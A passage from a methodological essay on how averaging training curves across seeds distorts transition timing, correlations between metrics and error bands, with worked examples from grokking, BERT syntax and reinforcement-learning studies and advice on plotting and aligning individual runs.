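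If the transition times were normally distributed and the jumps instantaneous, the averaged curve would have made 10% of its change by about step 4,950 at the lower rate and by about step 6,100 at the higher one. The higher rate would therefore appear to start changing later, even though its runs jumped earlier on average. Any threshold below about 25% of the total change would put the two settings in the wrong order. Three seeds per setting are too few to establish that the learning rate changed either the mean or the spread of the transition times, so the example shows only how differences of this size would look after averaging.

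Brain researchers face the same question about the height of a peak. People's averaged brain response to their own errors peaks higher when they are told to be accurate than when they are told to be fast, which could mean that they process errors more intensely. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions may reflect more neuro-cognitive alignment, not more intense error processing* considers another explanation, that the peaks in single trials vary less in timing under accuracy instructions and so produce a taller average.

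Dating the change in each run before comparing conditions avoids this confusion. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the full state of a run before it grokked and trained several copies from that state. In each copy, they briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, then restored it. They recorded when the copy first reached a given test accuracy and subtracted the undisturbed run's date. Late in the plateau, stronger increases in weight decay made grokking happen earlier and stronger decreases delayed it. Early in the plateau, the shifts followed no stable order. Because each comparison starts from one saved state, differences in timing between seeds cancel out.

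### Plateaus below the top

A mean accuracy curve that settles at 0.7 does not show whether seven of ten runs jumped from 0 to 1 and three never jumped, or whether all ten runs learned 70% of the task. In the first case, researchers would want to know why some seeds fail, and in the second, what part of the task the network cannot learn.

An average can combine runs with very different outcomes or be close to the accuracy of every run, and Hampton and colleagues report an example of each. In one configuration, two of ten runs crossed 95%, and the best test accuracy averaged 37.5% with a standard deviation of 42.4 percentage points. In another, on a different modulus, no run crossed 95%, and the average was 30.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The eight runs that did not cross 95% in the first configuration must have averaged over 20% to bring the overall average to 37.5%, so even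 that configuration is not a pure mixture of complete success and complete failure.

In general, if a share p of the runs succeed with an average score s, and the rest have an average score f, the overall mean is

p · s + (1 − p) · f.

A change in any of the three quantities changes the mean. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of different sizes, using hundreds of seeds for each size. One task was to add numbers longer than those in the training examples. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could do this and one that mostly could not. The researchers counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%, then plotted the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs separately. On a counting task, the overall mean fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the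 average of the successful runs did not fall.

Two sets of runs can also have nearly the same mean and standard deviation but different shares of successful runs. In the two-layer comparison by Hampton and colleagues, final test accuracy averaged 95.0% for the baseline (standard deviation 11.0 points) and 95.3% for the modified network (standard deviation 11.3 points). But 23 of the 25 baseline runs ended above 95%, compared with 20 of the 25 modified runs.

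A plateau may also depend on when training stopped. The mean of the invented runs stays at 0.9 from step 6,000 to step 8,800, so a researcher who stopped at step 8,000 would report a final accuracy of 90%. The missing 10% would come from one run that would have jumped 800 steps later.

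## How does averaging change the correlation between two metrics?

Two averaged training curves can match closely whatever the relation between the metrics in individual runs, because an averaged curve does not show which value came from which run. Researchers often plot two averaged curves together to argue that two changes are connected, for example that a network gains an ability when a certain component forms inside it. Even if both curves rise at the same steps, the two changes may not happen together in each run.

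### Three different correlations

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It is 1 if the paired values lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. For a set of runs with two metrics, A and B, a researcher can calculate r from three pairs of lists.

The averaged-curve correlation compares the mean of metric A across runs with the mean of metric B at each step. The within-run correlation compares A and B at each step of a single run, so ten runs give ten coefficients. The timing correlation compares the transition times of A and B across runs, so ten runs give ten pairs of times and one coefficient.

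The timing correlation is usually the one that matters, because it shows whether seeds that are late on A are also late on B. The other two use training steps as data points and are high whenever both metrics change in the same direction over training.

The invented example shows how far the three can differ. Metric A is the accuracy of the ten runs, and training lasts 10,000 steps.

Metric B jumps at the same ten steps as metric A, but in reverse order across runs. In the run where A jumps at step 2,000, B jumps at step 8,800. In the run where A jumps at step 2,400, B jumps at step 6,000, and so on. An averaged curve depends only on the set of jump steps, so the two averages are identical and their correlation is 1. Across runs, however, the jump times have a correlation of −0.74. Their rank correlation, which uses only the order of the times, is −1; the ordinary coefficient is weaker because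 the times are skewed. A jumps first in five runs, by up to 6,800 steps, and B jumps first in the other five.

Ten A curves can be matched with ten B curves in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them give the same two averages. The correlation between the averaged curves therefore contains no information about which A and B curves came from the same run.

**Metric B follows A by 200 steps in every run.** Each jump takes about 100 steps, so A finishes about 100 steps before B starts, and the lag is easy to see in a single run. The average of B is the average of A moved 200 steps to the right. Because A's jumps in different runs are at least 300 steps apart, the two averages never differ by more than 0.1, and they correlate at 0.99. The lag is only a tenth of the timing spread, so the averages would nearly overlap on a plot of the whole training period, and a reader would probably conclude that the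 two changes happen together.

The correlation is also symmetric in A and B, so it cannot show which changes first. The area between the averaged curves gives the mean lag, just as the area above a curve gives the mean of T. But a mean lag of 200 steps could also come from five runs in which B changes 1,200 steps after A and five in which it changes 800 steps before A.

**Metric B is a smooth ramp.** Suppose B rises in a straight line throughout training and is the same in every run. If A jumps at a fraction p of the way through, its variance over the run is p(1 − p). The variance of a ramp from 0 to 1 is 1/12, and the covariance of the two is p(1 − p)/2. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

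r = √(3p(1 − p)).

Suppose metric B rises linearly over training and the other metric jumps once in each run. In a single run, their correlation is largest when the jump comes exactly halfway through training, where it is √0.75, or about 0.87. If the jumps are spread evenly over training, the average of many runs is also a linear ramp, so its correlation with B is 1.

Averaging raises the correlation between A and B because the mean A curve varies less than the single-run curves, while its covariance with B equals the average of theirs. In the invented example, the variance of accuracy over training averages 0.20 in single runs and is 0.14 for the mean curve. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger coefficient. A learning rate that falls linearly would correlate just as strongly with the averaged accuracy, but negatively.

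| Metric B | Averaged curves | Single runs | Transition times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same jump steps, reverse order | 1.00 | 0.18 to 0.92 | −0.74 |
| 200 steps after A | 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Smooth ramp | 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.87 | B has no transition |

### Why a high correlation within one run is weak evidence

Calculating r separately for each run avoids the distortion from averaging, but a high value still says little. If A jumps at a fraction p of the run and B at a later fraction q, then

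r = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))).

The correlation r between A and B across the steps of a single run is positive wherever the two jumps fall. If A jumps a quarter of the way through training and B jumps three quarters of the way through, r is 1/3, even if the metrics are unrelated. In the reverse-order example, r was positive in every run, although B jumped earlier in the runs where A jumped later.

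Any two metrics that trend over training will correlate in this way. A standard significance test then overstates the evidence for a relationship, because it treats 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the network) as 1,000 independent observations. If each metric jumps once during a run, that run provides only one observation of how the two jumps are related.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings that drift slowly. Kenneth Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, points out that standard tests can find significant correlations between unrelated signals of this kind. He compared several remedies on simulated signals. One of the best-performing methods requires the experimenter to have generated one of the two signals at random, such as a sequence of stimuli. The experimenter can generate more such sequences and check how strongly they correlate with the recording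 by chance. Training metrics are not generated that way, but runs with other seeds can serve the same purpose.

Correlating the step-to-step changes in two metrics, instead of their values, removes the effect of a steady trend, but it misses the link between abrupt changes that happen at different steps. When B jumps 200 steps after A, A has stopped changing before B starts. The correlation between their changes is therefore about −0.01 in every run, even though the step at which one jumps perfectly predicts the step at which the other does. To detect the link, the researcher would have to allow for the lag, which requires finding when each metric jumps.

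### Order, lag and shuffled labels

A better method is to find the step at which each metric changes in each run, then report which changed first and by how many steps. If both orders were equally likely, metric A would change first in all of ten runs with a probability of 1 in 1,024. For three runs the probability is 1 in 8, so A changing first in all three is only suggestive.

Two changes can occur in the same order in every run without being connected. If A always changes between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and B always changes between steps 7,000 and 9,000, A will come first even if the two are unrelated. A scatter plot of the transition steps, with one point per run, A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, helps distinguish order from connection. Points above the diagonal are runs in which B changed later. If the changes are unrelated, the points show no trend, but if B follows A by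 a fixed lag, they lie on a line parallel to the diagonal.

Such a plot needs frequent checkpoints from many seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models handle ambiguous words, tracked the attention heads and performance of a small model, Pythia-14M, across nine seeds with 154 checkpoints each.

Shuffling run labels tests whether the link between the metrics is stronger than chance. The researcher leaves the A curves in place, randomly reassigns the B curves to runs, and recalculates the timing correlation or the average within-run correlation. Because each curve stays whole, shuffling preserves the trends and other patterns typical of training and removes only the link between two metrics from the same run. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the original, that give a correlation at least as strong as the original.

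When B follows A by 200 steps in every run, only the true pairing out of 3,628,800 gives a timing correlation of 1, so the p-value is 1 in 3,628,800. The test is severely limited when there are few seeds. Three runs allow only six pairings, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.17. The minimum is about 0.04 for four runs and 0.008 for five.

Even a strong correlation in timing does not show that A causes B, because a seed that slows down all learning would delay both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change A directly and observe what happens to B.

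The rule for dating transitions can also affect their apparent order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different language models acquired skills. When the study dated each skill to the point where performance passed 0.5, the orders in 36 pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.86. When the threshold was instead half of each model's best performance, the average correlation was 0.53 and the lowest for any pair was 0.09. A claim that one ability comes before another is more convincing if it holds under several rules.

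### Does syntactic attention come before grammatical ability?

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) made an influential claim about the order in which language models change during training. They trained BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and argue that grammatical ability depends on it.

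To measure the structure, they found the head for each type of grammatical relation whose strongest attention most often linked a word to its parent, the word it modifies. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words that these heads linked correctly. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable and the same sentence with "himself" is not. The model is correct if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

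Chen and colleagues plotted three seeds separately and dated each change to the sharpest upward bend in the curve. In all three runs, the attachment score jumped first and the BLiMP score followed. Both changes accompanied a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Averaging cannot have produced this order because each run is plotted separately, but three seeds is a small sample.

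They also examined MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 BERT runs with different seeds. Five of these runs include checkpoints saved during training. In all five, both scores appeared to rise within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first. The direct evidence for the order therefore comes from three seeds. Widely spaced checkpoints can make successive changes look simultaneous. If researchers tested the invented runs every 500 steps, a checkpoint would fall within a 200-step lag only about 40% of the time.

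Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and the BLiMP score, and they describe this as clear in the scatter plot. They also report an R² of −317, which must measure something other than the fit of an ordinary regression line to its own data, because that R² cannot be negative. The result concerns final scores, not transition times. If every run has already made both transitions, the remaining differences between seeds may be unrelated even if the first transition was necessary for the second.

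Their experiments on the training process provide stronger evidence. They added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. When this penalty applied throughout training, neither transition appeared clearly, and the BLiMP score after 100,000 steps was 67%, compared with 74% in normal training (both averaged over three seeds). When they moved the attention transition to other points in training, the BLiMP transition still came after it, which is hard to explain by chance.

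Rewarding syntactic attention did not raise the final BLiMP score, which stayed at 74%. This attention may therefore be necessary for grammatical ability, though more of it may not help. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could affect something closely related to syntactic attention rather than the attention itself.

Later work partly supports this order. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tested it in next-word prediction models, dating each change by a threshold instead of the sharpest bend. In Pythia models, the attachment score jumped after about 512 million tokens of training, and a sudden rise in the BLiMP score followed immediately. In small GPT-2 models, the BLiMP score had already been rising since about 4 million tokens. It paused between 32 and 64 million tokens, when the attention structure formed, and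 then rose again, so only the second part of the improvement followed the attention transition. Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the BLiMP score here too, and stronger suppression lowered it further.

Aoyama and Wilcox also made a scatter plot of when the specialized heads emerged against when the model's predictions best matched how long people take to read each word. The two times nearly coincided for three of four sets of reading data, across models whose transition times ranged over three orders of magnitude. But the points in this plot represent models with different sizes and batch sizes (the number of examples processed per step), not different seeds. A setting that slows all learning would delay both events and produce the same pattern. Comparing seeds with all settings fixed rules out that explanation.

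A study with more seeds supports a general link between attention and ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Capabilities emerged sharply, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required. The study did not test the order that Chen and colleagues reported for grammar.

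Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a small BERT model on fixed datasets of different sizes and measured each run at its best checkpoint, instead of following a model through training. The attachment score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. In ordinary training, a model sees more data with every step, so two changes could coincide because both require about the same amount of data, even if neither causes the other. They did not measure BLiMP scores, so the experiment does not show whether this applies to grammar.

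### When a sharp change survives averaging

Catteau and colleagues found a sharp rise even though their curves are averages over five runs. The width formula implies that a sharp change stays sharp after averaging when the spread in its timing across runs is small compared with its width. This may be true of the induction heads that Aoyama and colleagues studied.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports several simultaneous sharp changes in averaged curves. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds and 600 epochs. At each checkpoint they had the model generate 30,000 characters and split the output into words. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

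They then cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, for which the index is 1. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution of counts differs from a Poisson distribution. Both measures had a cusp (a sharp peak or dip) at epochs 230 to 250. At about the same time, the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked. The training and validation losses showed no such change.

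All the curves are means over the five seeds, with a band of one standard deviation. Averaging nearly erases brief spikes when their timing varies between runs, so a cusp about 20 epochs wide implies that the transition times were spread over no more than about 20 epochs, or 8% of the number of epochs before the transition. Researchers have measured similar spreads for grokking.

One unusual seed could also produce a cusp in the mean. If a single run out of five had a spike of height h and the others had none, the mean would peak at 0.2h. The standard deviation at that step would be about 0.45h, more than twice the mean's peak. The error band would therefore widen abruptly, so a cusp with a narrow band must come from most of the runs.

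Narrow cusps also limit how far apart the two changes can be within a run. If all five runs change on both metrics between epochs 230 and 250, the two changes in each run are at most 20 epochs apart. In this case, the averages support the claim that the metrics change at about the same time. They do not show which metric changes first, or whether a seed that is late on one metric is late on the other.

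Hong and Hong's metrics are not independent, although they present the agreement between several of them as evidence against a measurement artefact. The index of dispersion and the divergence come from the same counts. A rise in the share of correct words would also be enough to change the index. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window of 21 then has an index of dispersion of 1 − p, and the number of incorrect words has an index of p. As p rises, the index for correct words falls from near 1 and the index for incorrect words climbs towards 1. Hong and Hong report this same pattern and interpret it as a reorganization of how the model forms words.

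The paper is also inconsistent about when the transition happens. It puts the cusps at epochs 230 to 250, but describes step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as corresponding precisely to the cusps. Recording when each metric changes in each of the five runs would give a direct estimate of how much the timing varies. It would also show whether the metrics change in the same order in every seed, and whether word length changes with the cusps or up to 100 epochs later.

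## What do plots of individual runs show that a mean and its error band hide?

The narrow band around Hong and Hong's cusps was informative because it showed one standard deviation. A standard-error band would have been less than half as wide with five runs, and would have narrowed further with each added seed. Readers cannot always tell which kind of band a plot shows. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) examined how reinforcement-learning papers present their learning curves and found that practices varied and that some papers did not state their choices.

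### What each kind of band measures

The standard error and the confidence interval measure the precision of the mean. A 95% confidence interval usually extends above and below the mean by a multiple of the standard error that depends on the number of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the multiple as 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for 1,000, assuming roughly normal data. Both bands shrink towards zero width as the number of runs grows.

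The standard deviation measures how much the runs differ, so with more runs it settles at a fixed value. So does the interquartile range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the runs' values at each step. A tolerance interval is meant to contain a chosen share of all possible runs, say 90%, with a stated confidence. Patterson and colleagues construct it from percentiles of the observed runs, set further apart when there are few runs. A band from the lowest run to the highest can widen but never narrow as researchers add seeds. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which trained an image classifier with 500 seeds, draws this band and a standard deviation band around the same mean.

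At step 3,300 of the invented example, five runs have an accuracy of 1 and five an accuracy of 0. The table compares the error bands at that step with those for 1,000 runs split the same way.

| Band | 10 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Standard deviation | −0.03 to 1.03 | 0 to 1 |
| Interquartile range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
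| Lowest to highest run | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With 1,000 runs, a standard error band would be thin and the mean curve smooth, so a reader might conclude that all the runs were close to 0.5. The spread in when the runs change would still be about 2,000 steps.

### Checking a band for misaligned jumps

If a share m of the runs has an accuracy of 1 and the rest have an accuracy of 0, the mean is m and the variance is

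m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m² = m(1 − m).

When every run has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, the standard deviation across runs is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean. It is 0.3 when the mean is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.5 when the mean is 0.5. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n gives slightly larger values, such as 0.53 instead of 0.5 for ten runs.) If any run is strictly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is smaller for the same mean.

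In a published figure of a metric that jumps from 0 to 1, a standard deviation band that widens to 0.5 when the mean is halfway up and closes again at the top is a sign that runs jumped at different steps. If half the runs jumped early and the others never did, the band would also reach 0.5, but it would stay that wide until training ended. For a metric that jumps from a to b, the standard deviation can be at most √(F(1 − F)) times the size of the jump, where F is the share of the change that the mean has completed. If a figure shows the standard error, multiplying it by √n gives the standard deviation, where n is the number of runs.

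The check also works on a single reported number. Hampton and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 37.5% for one configuration. The standard deviation is 42.4 points, close to the largest possible for that mean (about 50 points), so most runs must have been far from the average.

A band below the limit can give a rough idea of how abrupt the runs were. If the slope of each jump and the distribution of transition times are both bell-shaped, the standard deviation halfway up is

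√(arcsin(σ² / (σ² + w²)) / 2π).

The standard deviation across runs at the midpoint of the mean curve is 0.49 when the timing spread σ is 20 times the transition width w, 0.45 when it is five times w, 0.29 when the two are equal and 0.18 when σ is half of w. The width of the mean curve gives σ² + w², so σ and w can be estimated from the mean and band together, but not from the mean alone. The estimate assumes that all runs start and finish at the same levels, and it can't determine the finer shape of individual runs. For example, the ten two-stage runs described earlier have the same mean as the invented runs but would give a standard deviation of 0.45 at step 3,300 instead of 0.5, which is also the value for single-stage runs with σ five times w.

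### Medians at each step

Some researchers plot the median of the runs at each step because a few extreme runs cannot move it far. For runs that jump from 0 to 1, the median is 0 until half of them have jumped and 1 afterwards. The median curve is therefore about as abrupt as a single run. (With an even number of runs it can pause halfway. For the invented runs it would stay at 0.5 from step 3,300 to step 3,700.)

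If all runs follow the same rising curve and differ only in the step T at which they jump, their pointwise median is that same curve with its jump at the median T. Unlike the mean, the median preserves the width of the transition, but it completely hides the spread in T, since it would look the same if every run jumped at nearly the same step.

Adding the interquartile range makes the spread in timing visible again. The upper edge of the band jumps once a quarter of the runs have jumped, and the lower edge jumps once three quarters have. Between those steps, about 2,700 and 4,900 for the invented runs, the band fills the full height of the plot.

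The median is a poor choice for showing brief spikes. If fewer than half of the runs are spiking at any one step, the median stays at the baseline throughout, while the mean would at least show a low bump.

One compromise is the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. When runs jump abruptly, it starts to rise once 25% of them have jumped and stops rising at 75%. It looks steeper than the ordinary mean only because it ignores the earliest and latest runs. Patterson and colleagues warn that dropping runs can hide real failures. In their experiments with DQN, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, a few runs failed catastrophically on nearly every task. In a simulated moon landing, some agents (the programs being trained) flew away.

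### Ranking whole runs

A standard deviation band can leave out a large group of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the algorithms PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds per task. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs 1 million. Each run's score was its average return over all attempts at the task during training, where return is the total reward in one attempt.

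Tanaka and Mahmood then tested whether each set of 100 scores could have come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the sets showed no significant departure. With 100 runs, the test can detect departures too small to matter, but some were large. Several distributions were lopsided, and others had two peaks.

On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near 0, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. If 70% of runs score s and 30% score 0, the mean is 0.7s and the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.46s, so the band's lower edge is at 0.24s. When runs form two tight groups of unequal size, the smaller group always lies outside the band. At step 6,000 of the invented example, the band extends from 0.6 to 1.2, so it excludes the one run still at 0 and includes accuracies above 1, which are impossible.

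Tanaka and Mahmood argue that researchers who want to show how runs differ should summarize whole runs instead of each step separately. In the pendulum task, the mean curve and the edges of the band showed trends that no run followed. They propose run-wise percentile highlighting, which ranks the runs by score and draws those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in strong colour and the others faintly behind them, so that every line in the plot shows an actual run.

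They also report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the range of possible scores. The gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment, across 21 tasks on which all the compared algorithms had some success. In their supervised-learning experiments, where networks learned from labelled examples, it was at most 5%. On one pole-balancing task, the plotted 5th percentile curve of TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, showed failures that were not visible in the narrow standard error band.

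For runs that jump from 0 to 1, ranking by average accuracy is the same as ranking by transition time. A run that jumps at step T in S steps of training has an average accuracy of 1 − T/S. With S = 10,000, the invented runs would range from 0.80 for the earliest to 0.12 for the latest. If the runs also end at different levels, the average depends on both when a run jumps and what level it reaches. For example, a run that jumps to 1 halfway through training has the same average as one that stays at 0.5 throughout. Ranking by T directly is better in that case.

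The method works best with many runs, but 100 runs of a large language model would cost too much. With five runs, the 5th percentile is essentially the worst run, as Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge. They also smooth their curves by dividing training into 100 equal bins and averaging within each, so a PPO jump in their plots cannot look much narrower than 100,000 steps.

Functional boxplots, which Sun and Genton introduced in 2011, also rank whole curves, but by how central they are. For every pair of runs, the method calculates the share of training during which a given curve lies between the two. The curve with the highest average share is the median curve. A shaded envelope covers the most central half of the curves, from their lowest to highest value at each step. The method extends the envelope up and down by 1.5 times its height and labels any curve that leaves this wider region as an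 outlier.

Functional boxplots work badly for abrupt jumps. In the invented example, the central half of the runs jump between steps 2,700 and 4,200. The envelope has no height before or after that interval, so extending it by 1.5 times its height adds nothing there. The other five runs jump too early or too late to stay inside it, so half of the runs count as outliers. Xie, Kurtek and colleagues (2017), in *A Geometric Approach to Visualization of Variability in Functional Data*, criticize functional boxplots for handling timing differences poorly and for building the envelope separately at each step. They separate each curve's timing from its height and make one boxplot-like display for timing and another for height.

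### Drawing every run

The simplest alternative is to draw each run as a thin line. Patterson and colleagues do this for 30 agents learning to navigate a maze, with the mean as a thick line on top. Marking each transition helps when lines overlap. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a dot where each agent begins to reliably reach its target before the time limit, then shifts the curves to start at the dots.

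Lines become hard to tell apart as runs are added. If the transition times of 100 runs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, jumps in the middle of the rise would be about 50 steps apart, or half a percent of the width of a 10,000-step plot. The lines would also overlap before and after the jumps. In *PlotTwist*, a paper on software for plotting biological measurements over time, Goedhart (2020) suggests rules of thumb: lines for up to about 20 objects, a small separate panel for each object for up to about 100, and a heat map for ten to several hundred. Tanaka and Mahmood found plots of 100 faint lines clear enough, but their readers need to follow only the three highlighted runs.

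Small panels, one per run, work well for comparing two metrics because each panel can show both curves and which changed first. All panels need the same axes, or jumps at different steps may seem to line up.

A heat map gives each run one row, with training steps along the horizontal axis and colour for the value of the metric. *Visualising and modelling changes in categorical variables in longitudinal studies* calls it a lasagne plot, as opposed to the "spaghetti" of many crossing lines. If researchers sort the rows by transition time, with the earliest run at the bottom, the boundary between the colours for low and high accuracy has the same shape as the averaged accuracy curve, since its height at each step is the number of runs that have jumped. Each row also shows how abruptly that run changed, but exact values are harder to read from colour than from the height of a line.

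A second heat map with its rows in the same order can show whether runs that change earlier on metric A also change earlier on metric B. If B always changes a fixed number of steps after A, the boundaries in the two maps slope the same way. In the reverse-order example, where A and B have identical averaged curves, the boundaries would slope in opposite directions.

Plots of individual runs can also show why two reported scores differ. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) plots the mean of three seeds beside the separate runs, whose scores peaked at about steps 70, 95 and 150. The paper's table reports the average of the three peaks, 31.11%, which is higher than the peak of the averaged curve. The average of the peaks is always at least as high as the peak of the average, and the two are equal only if every run is at its peak at the same step.

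Plotting runs separately also distinguishes fluctuation within a run from differences between runs, which an error band combines. In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for not averaging in the comparison of iteration orders mentioned earlier. In ordinary training, each new batch of examples acts on the weights last, so its noise keeps the network moving. Dherin and colleagues instead restart from the initial weights at every step and apply all batches so far, newest first. The updates that follow reduce the newest batch's effect, so each run settles at a point that differs from seed to seed.

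### Choosing one run to highlight

Patterson and colleagues trained 50 DQN agents on a task called Mountain Car and found that the mean curve matched none of them. They therefore also plotted the agent whose average return over training was the median. That agent's curve fluctuated considerably more from step to step than the mean curve did.

A highlighted run can give a false impression of what is typical even when the others are visible. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, follows a small transformer trained on modular addition for 20,000 epochs. One figure shows the run with seed 42 in bold colour over four grey runs and divides training into five stages, based on seed 42 alone, that end with test accuracy falling to 0.46. Verma states that the pattern is clearest in this run and that only one or two of the other four collapse at the end. In a wider comparison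 of 20 runs at four levels of weight decay, 16 kept their accuracy. The figure's grey lines and caption make clear that the collapse is not typical, but a reader who looked only at the bold line would assume it was.

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* warns that researchers may search for a good or bad seed without realizing it. In the invented example, choosing the run that jumps earliest instead of the one that jumps at step 3,300 would make learning appear 1,300 steps faster. Choosing the run that best illustrates a claim is worse, because if metric A came before metric B in only half of all runs, a researcher with ten seeds would still have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one run with A first.

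To avoid this, researchers can fix a rule before training begins:

1. Write down the seeds, the length of training and the rule for dating T.
2. Afterwards, sort all runs by T, with censored runs last.
3. Highlight the middle run, or the earlier of the two middle runs if their number is even. Break ties by the lower seed number.
4. Draw every other run faintly behind it, and state the highlighted run's seed and rank.

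In the invented example, this selects the run that jumps at step 3,300. If most runs never jump, it selects a run with no jump, which is then the typical result.

The middle run is typical in its timing but may be unusual in other ways, such as the order in which two metrics change, so a claim about order should rest on a count over all runs. Plots also can't show behaviour that did not occur in the sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly, and calculate that a sample of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time. A sample of 20 would still include none about 36% of the time. Hu and colleagues, whose study of 40 seeds also appeared as *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), recommend many seeds for the same reason.

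## How are runs aligned on a transition, and can alignment create a false jump?

Plots of individual runs get crowded as runs are added, so a researcher may still want a single curve. If the runs change abruptly at different steps, the researcher can shift each run so that its transition falls at step zero, then average them. The resulting curve, the aligned mean, can show how abrupt a typical transition is. It can also show a jump that never happened, because the rule for choosing step zero sorts high values to one side and low values to the other.

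### Shifting before averaging

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a landmark, a feature of the curve that can be dated in every run, and write down the rule for dating it.
2. Apply the rule to each run i to get its transition time Tᵢ. Set aside the runs in which the rule finds no transition, and report how many there are.
3. Replace each training step t with the offset u = t − Tᵢ, so that every landmark falls at u = 0.
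4. At each offset, average the runs that have a value there. If n(u) runs do, the aligned mean is a(u) = (sum of xᵢ(Tᵢ + u) over those runs) / n(u).
5. Plot n(u) underneath.

In the invented example, the aligned mean accuracy rises from 0 before the landmark to 1 after it in about 100 steps, as it does in each individual run. The plain mean takes 4,000 steps to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The last step of the procedure matters because shifted runs no longer start and end together. If training lasts 10,000 steps, the run that jumps at step 2,000 has only 2,000 steps before its landmark, and the run that jumps at step 8,800 has only 1,200 after it.

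| Offset from the jump | −8,000 | −5,000 | −3,000 | −2,000 to 1,200 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs contributing | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Outside the range that all runs share, the aligned mean can move just because runs enter or leave it. Among Harris's rats, for example, those that started responding later reached a higher final level. Far to the right of the landmark, only the early starters would remain, so the aligned mean would fall even though no rat had got worse. It is safest to draw conclusions only from the shared range.

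Žauhar, Bajšanski and Domijan (2016), in *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, handled uneven lengths differently. They aligned people on the last block of a learning task and looked back over five blocks. If someone had finished in fewer than five, the researchers filled the gaps with that person's results from the last block available. This keeps the number of people constant, but some of the averaged values are assumed rather than measured.

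### Five ways to date a transition

The simplest landmark is a sustained threshold crossing. With measurements Δ steps apart, T is the first step t at which

x(t), x(t + Δ), …, x(t + (k − 1)Δ) are all at least c.

With k = 1, the transition is the first crossing, so a single lucky value can determine its step. A larger k reduces this risk but may miss real transitions in unstable runs. Most of the grokking runs that Hampton and colleagues followed fell back below 95% at some point, so requiring them to stay at or above 95% until the end of training would have placed their transitions much later, or found none.

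Chen and colleagues instead look for the greatest change of slope:

T = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The two brackets are the rise over the next Δ steps and the rise over the previous Δ steps. Their difference is largest where a flat curve turns steeply upward, so the rule finds the step where a rise starts. On a falling loss, the same formula finds the end of the fall, where a steep curve flattens. A researcher who wants the start of the fall has to reverse the sign.

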